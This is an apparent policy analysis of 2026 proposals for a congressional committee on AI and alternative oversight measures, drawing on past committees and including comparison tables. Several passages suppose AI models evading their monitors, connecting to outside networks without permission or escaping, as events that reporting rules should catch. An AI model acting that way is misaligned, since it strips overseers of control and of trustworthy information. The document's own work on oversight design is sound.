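Van Hollen responded to Hickenlooper by proposing a bipartisan joint committee that would hear from a range of experts and develop bipartisan legislation. He argued that AI touches every standing committee in the Senate, according to *Chris Van Hollen unveils AI plan in Chuck Schumer Senate Majority Leader battle* (Giella, 2026). He also wanted to strengthen the existing committees' oversight and bring back the Office of Technology Assessment, which used to advise Congress on technical matters.

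The Center for American Progress, a left-leaning think tank, proposes a joint select committee because of automated AI research, in which AI systems develop AI. Its article *A Congressional Joint Select Committee on AI Is the Best Chance* calls the potential threat serious and urgent enough for Congress to act decisively.

A joint committee would let officials brief members of both chambers on a secret program at the same time, so neither chamber would depend on the other for information. But unlike the Joint Committee on Atomic Energy, today's joint committees can't report bills.

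The table compares four of the proposals, as their sponsors and press accounts have described them.

| Proposal | Membership | Subpoena power | Power to report bills | Access to secrets | Duration |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gallego: Senate select committee | Bipartisan, including its leaders; size not stated | Yes | Not stated; would recommend legislation | Not stated | From January 2027; no end date stated |
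| Hickenlooper: Senate select committee | Not stated | Not stated | Not stated | Not stated | Not stated |
| House Democrats: House select committee | Not stated | Yes | Not stated | Not stated | Not stated |
| Van Hollen: joint committee | Bipartisan, from both chambers | Not stated | Not stated; would develop legislation | Not stated | Not stated |

### Objections and the leadership's response

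A senator proposed a select committee on AI while Senate Democrats were still debating how best to regulate AI quickly, according to the Associated Press' *Senator proposes select committee on AI as Democrats hope to move quickly* (November 20, 2026). Senators from both parties objected to a new committee. Ted Cruz, the outgoing chair of Senate Commerce, defended the existing committees. Ron Wyden, the senior Democrat on Senate Finance, wanted specifics, and some incoming chairs feared it would be disruptive.

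Wyden's objection is hard to dismiss because so many cells in the table are marked "not stated". Cruz had an obvious interest in protecting his own committee, but some evidence supported his position. In September he was negotiating an AI safety bill with Amy Klobuchar, a Minnesota Democrat, and John Thune, the Republican majority leader, according to IAPP. So senators could work across party lines without a new committee, although Congress had not passed such a bill by early December.

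The incoming chairs would lose jurisdiction over part of a prominent subject just as they gained the power to act on it. House Democrats face the same difficulty. IAPP said members of committees that already oversee AI could be an obstacle to Foster and Lieu's plan.

The sponsors mainly respond that a new committee would supplement the work of existing ones. Hickenlooper said it would complement them, and Van Hollen would strengthen them at the same time. Neither publicly explained which committee would get a bill that both the new committee and Senate Commerce wanted. Gallego argued that Congress needn't resolve every disagreement among experts before acting. That is a good reason to act soon, but it doesn't answer Wyden's question about how the committee would work.

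As of early December, neither chamber is publicly known to have decided to create an AI committee. Senate Democrats elected Schumer majority leader over Van Hollen on December 1 by 38 votes to 12 (ABC News, *Chuck Schumer elected Senate majority leader, staving off challenge from Van Hollen*, 2026). Two days later, Schumer named his leadership team, in which Van Hollen's ally Bernie Sanders remained chair of outreach (Stanton, *Chuck Schumer reveals Senate Democratic leadership team*, 2026).

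Schumer seems more likely to rely on the existing committees. His spokesperson told Newsweek in November that he had been working for months with incoming chairs on an AI agenda for January. He took a similar approach in 2023. According to Bloomberg Government's *AI Threat Unites Bipartisan Senate Group Helmed by Schumer*, he expected each committee to advise on AI within its own jurisdiction and predicted a package of legislation within months.

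The 2023 effort included nine private "AI Insight Forums" for senators and led to a policy report, but many AI bills from that period stalled. Hickok and Rotenberg (2026), in *The Next Senate Leader Must Avoid Closed-Door Hearings on AI*, say the private format contributed to the failure because the public never learned enough about the proposals. Schumer blamed Republicans for leaving the negotiations. Public hearings might have helped but would not have been enough by themselves, since the FRONTIER Act stalled despite wide publicity. Hickok and Rotenberg's criticism would apply equally to a new select committee that did most of its work in private.

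### Can a committee matter if it can't write bills?

In 2007, the House tried a committee that could investigate and make recommendations but not report bills. Speaker Nancy Pelosi created the Select Committee on Energy Independence and Global Warming, led by Ed Markey. John Dingell, who chaired Energy and Commerce, said such committees were as useful as "feathers on a fish". Pelosi let his committee keep control of climate legislation.

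The select committee could also issue subpoenas, and in 2008 it voted to subpoena the Environmental Protection Agency for documents about whether greenhouse gases endangered the public. But the major climate bill that the House passed in 2009 came from Energy and Commerce, where Markey helped write it as chair of one of that committee's subcommittees. The bill died in the Senate, and the new Republican majority let the select committee lapse in January 2011.

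The House select committee on China, created in 2023, had more success under the same limit. In March 2024 its Republican chair and senior Democrat introduced a bill to ban TikTok unless its Chinese owner sold the app. Energy and Commerce approved it 50 to 0 two days later, and a version became law the next month. A select committee's proposal can therefore become law quickly when the standing committee agrees with it. If Energy and Commerce had opposed the TikTok bill, the China committee could have done little except publicize the disagreement.

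A committee limited to recommendations could still publish its findings and call the director of a national AI program to testify, but the director would know that the committee could not itself write safety conditions into law.

### How did a temporary committee become permanent?

The Senate moved faster on space, creating a special committee on February 6, 1958, four months after the Soviet Union launched Sputnik, the first artificial satellite. Lyndon Johnson, the majority leader, chaired it, and its members included senior figures from the committees that might have resisted it, such as Richard Russell, the chair of Armed Services. The committee handled the bill creating NASA, which became law on July 29.

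Five days earlier, the Senate had voted to create a permanent space committee. Many members of the special committee joined it, so their expertise carried over. The new committee had jurisdiction over NASA, while Armed Services kept jurisdiction over space weapons and military operations. The space committee could review military space activities but could not write laws on them.

A similar arrangement for AI could give a new committee control of legislation on a civilian program and a right to review military programs. It would work best if the new committee's chair had as much influence as Johnson did and if the chairs of the affected committees had seats on it. Conditions were easier in 1958 because NASA was a new agency, whereas committees already claim jurisdiction over most federal AI work.

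NASA had a dedicated oversight committee but did not tell it everything. After a fire killed three Apollo astronauts on the launchpad in January 1967, Senator Walter Mondale learned of an earlier NASA review that had severely criticized the spacecraft's main contractor. NASA had not given the committee that review, and Mondale later accused the agency of "evasiveness". An AI committee could also fail to receive a critical safety report unless the law required the program to send such reports to Congress.

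In 1977 the Senate reorganized its committees and gave the space committee's work to Senate Commerce.

### What would a new committee need to see secrets?

The Senate Intelligence Committee shows how a new committee can gain access to secret programs. In 1975 the Senate created a temporary committee under Frank Church to investigate abuses by intelligence agencies. In May 1976 it replaced that committee with a permanent one that could write legislation and authorize spending. Leaders of the Armed Services Committee tried to exclude the Defense Department's intelligence agencies from the new committee's legislative authority, but the Senate rejected the attempt.

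The change was easier to accept because the new committee reserved seats for members of the affected committees and shared some bills with them. The majority party also had only one more seat than the minority, and the minority chose the vice chair. Gallego's call for bipartisan leadership would fit this model.

The 1976 resolution said that agencies should keep the committee informed, but it could not by itself require them to disclose secrets, because a Senate resolution is not a law. In 1978 President Carter ordered agencies to keep the committee informed, and in 1980 Congress made this a legal duty. Members could initially serve on the committee for no more than eight years, which reduced the risk that they would grow too close to the agencies. The Senate dropped that limit in 2004, partly because it caused the committee to lose expertise.

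An administration could refuse to tell a new select committee on AI about a secret Defense Department program. The laws on secret programs specify which committees must receive notice, either by name or by their jurisdiction over the agency, and neither chamber can amend those laws alone. Members who also sat on Armed Services might know about the program but be unable to tell their colleagues on the AI committee.

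Congress could close this gap by passing a law giving the new committee the same notices as the committees already named. That law would need the president's signature or a veto override. Until then, reserving seats for members of Armed Services, Intelligence and Appropriations would at least let the committee's members ask better questions.

### What if the other committees keep their jurisdiction?

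The homeland security committees show the risk of creating a committee without giving it control of its subject. In 2003 the House set up a select committee to oversee the new Department of Homeland Security and advise on a permanent arrangement. Several chairs of standing committees sat on it, and some used their seats to defend their existing jurisdiction. Johnson had better results when he brought potential opponents onto the space committee, but as majority leader he could also shape what they got in return.

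The permanent House committee created in 2005 gained responsibility for overall homeland security policy and for the management of the Department of Homeland Security. Judiciary kept jurisdiction over immigration policy, and Transportation kept jurisdiction over most of the Coast Guard's work. The Senate gave homeland security to its Governmental Affairs committee in 2004 but excluded the Coast Guard, the Transportation Security Administration, the Secret Service and other parts of the department.

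An AI committee could end up in a similar position if Armed Services kept jurisdiction over military AI, Intelligence over the NSA, and the science committees over the laboratories. It would then add another set of hearings and requests without reducing the number of committees that had to agree on a law.

The House has also used a temporary committee that coordinated others without replacing them. In 1977, Speaker Tip O'Neill wanted quick action on President Carter's energy plan, so the House created a 40-member committee drawn mainly from the standing committees that claimed jurisdiction over the plan. Each standing committee worked on its part under a deadline. The temporary committee then combined the parts and proposed changes, and the House passed the bill within four months of creating the committee. The Senate split up the plan, and Congress did not finish work on it until late 1978.

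This model would address some of the chairs' fears of disruption, because they would keep jurisdiction over their subjects. It would suit a law creating a national AI program, but it would not provide oversight after the bill passed.

### How easily could each chamber create one?

The House could create a select committee by majority vote on January 3, when it adopts its rules. In the Senate, ending debate on a contested resolution normally takes 60 votes. Democrats will have at most 56 seats, so they would need Republican support even for a temporary committee. If the resolution amended the Senate's standing rules, for example to add a permanent committee, ending debate could require two-thirds of the senators voting.

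Both chambers must approve a joint committee, and they can do so by concurrent resolution, which does not go to the president. Senate Republicans could therefore block either kind of committee, but President Trump could not veto it.

### Changes that need no new committee

The House could name one existing committee to lead on a national AI program, such as House Science if the program is civilian or Armed Services if it is military, and write the choice into its rules in January. Other committees could still investigate, but the lead committee would be expected to draft the law and check whether the program complied. In the Senate, party leaders and committee chairs could informally agree on a lead committee. Naming a lead would reduce delay without requiring members to learn a new subject from scratch, but it would not entitle House Science to know about a secret military program.

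#### Joint hearings

Committees can also question witnesses jointly, as the Senate Commerce and Judiciary committees did in April 2018 with Mark Zuckerberg, Facebook's chief executive. The format avoided a fight over which committee would hear from him. But 44 senators took part and each had about five minutes, which left little time for follow-up questions.

Committees can examine a problem more deeply if their staff investigate it together. After the attack on the Capitol in January 2021, two Senate committees held joint hearings and published a bipartisan report that June, which found that the Capitol Police chief could not quickly call in the National Guard. That December, Congress let the chief ask for the Guard directly. A joint inquiry into an AI program's safety tests could combine one committee's technical knowledge with another's access to the agency.

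Who takes part in a briefing depends on who organizes it. In November 2026, Republicans excluded the House Intelligence Committee from a planned briefing by Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang. *House Democrats fume as GOP cuts Intelligence Committee out of Jensen Huang briefing* (Solender and Curi, 2026) reports that Democratic sources said their party had no part in the decision.

#### Reporting duties in the program's own law

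Congress could write reporting duties into the law that created or funded the program. The law might require notice within seven days whenever a model failed a specified safety test, evaded its monitors or connected to an outside network without permission. It could name the committees that must be notified, including at least one with civilian expertise, and apply regardless of which agency led the program.

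A mandatory reporting rule would close the gap that lets a Defense Department special access program avoid reporting an accidental break-in. The rule would need to define precisely which events must be reported, because an agency could otherwise decide that an embarrassing event was not a "significant" failure. Congress would also need an inspector general or outside tester to check that the program reported everything it should.

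A president who objected to these duties could veto the law. Congress would have the best chance of getting them accepted when the president wanted something from it, such as money for a much larger data center. Congress could also attach the duties to the NDAA, as it has done with other AI provisions.

#### Wider access and technical help

Congress could let more members and staff examine secret AI work. In September, Schumer sought a classified briefing for all senators on how the administration tests powerful models, restricts technology transfers to China and prepares for AI-enabled cyberattacks, according to the staff report *Schumer seeks classified Senate briefing on AI risks and China* (2026). Such a briefing doesn't give senators a continuing right to see test results or give technical staff time to study the evidence.

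Each chamber could allow more aides to hold high-level clearances and could hire a few AI specialists to serve all the committees with access. But the executive branch would still decide who gets into each special access program unless Congress changed the law. Congress could guarantee access for a small number of cleared specialists chosen jointly by both parties, which would help members understand briefings while letting only a few more people know the secret.

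Van Hollen's proposed technical office could provide such specialists. Congress could revive the Office of Technology Assessment mainly by funding it and appointing its board, since the law that created it is still in force. In 2019, House appropriators proposed $6 million to restart it, but the final spending law left the money out. A revived office could judge the quality of an AI program's safety tests, though it would need guaranteed access if the program were secret, and committees would still have to act on its advice.

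Several of these changes would work better together. A new committee without access to secret information would not find out about a secret program, and a notice of a failed test would achieve little if no one who received it understood it. For a secret program, a reporting requirement and a few specialists with security clearances would probably help more than a select committee that had neither.

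| Option | Failure it addresses | What it leaves untouched | Who must approve it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Select committee without power to report bills | No committee makes AI its main subject | Standing committees' control of bills; legal rights to secret information | The chamber creating it; 60 Senate votes to end debate if contested |
| Permanent committee with power to report bills | Divided responsibility for writing the law | Separate appropriations; notice of secret programs unless the law changes | The chamber creating it; possibly two-thirds in the Senate to end debate |
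| Joint committee | The two chambers receive different information | Standing committees' control of bills, unless it gains legislative power; legal rights to secret information | Both chambers |
| Designated lead committee | Each committee leaves the work to another | Programs outside its jurisdiction; lack of technical staff | The House, by rule; Senate leaders and chairs, by agreement |
| Joint hearings and investigations | Committees hear only part of the evidence | Responsibility for fixing a fault; witnesses' refusal to disclose secrets | The chairs involved |
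| Reporting duties in the program's law | Congress never learns of a failed test or escape | Members' ability to understand the report; willingness to act | Both chambers and the president, or two-thirds of each chamber over a veto |
| Wider access for members and staff | Those briefed cannot consult anyone with expertise | Whether the program reports faults honestly | Each chamber for its own staff rules; the executive branch or a new law for program access |
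| Technical office for Congress | Committees cannot judge safety tests | Access to secret results; power to order changes | Both chambers and the president, through a spending law |
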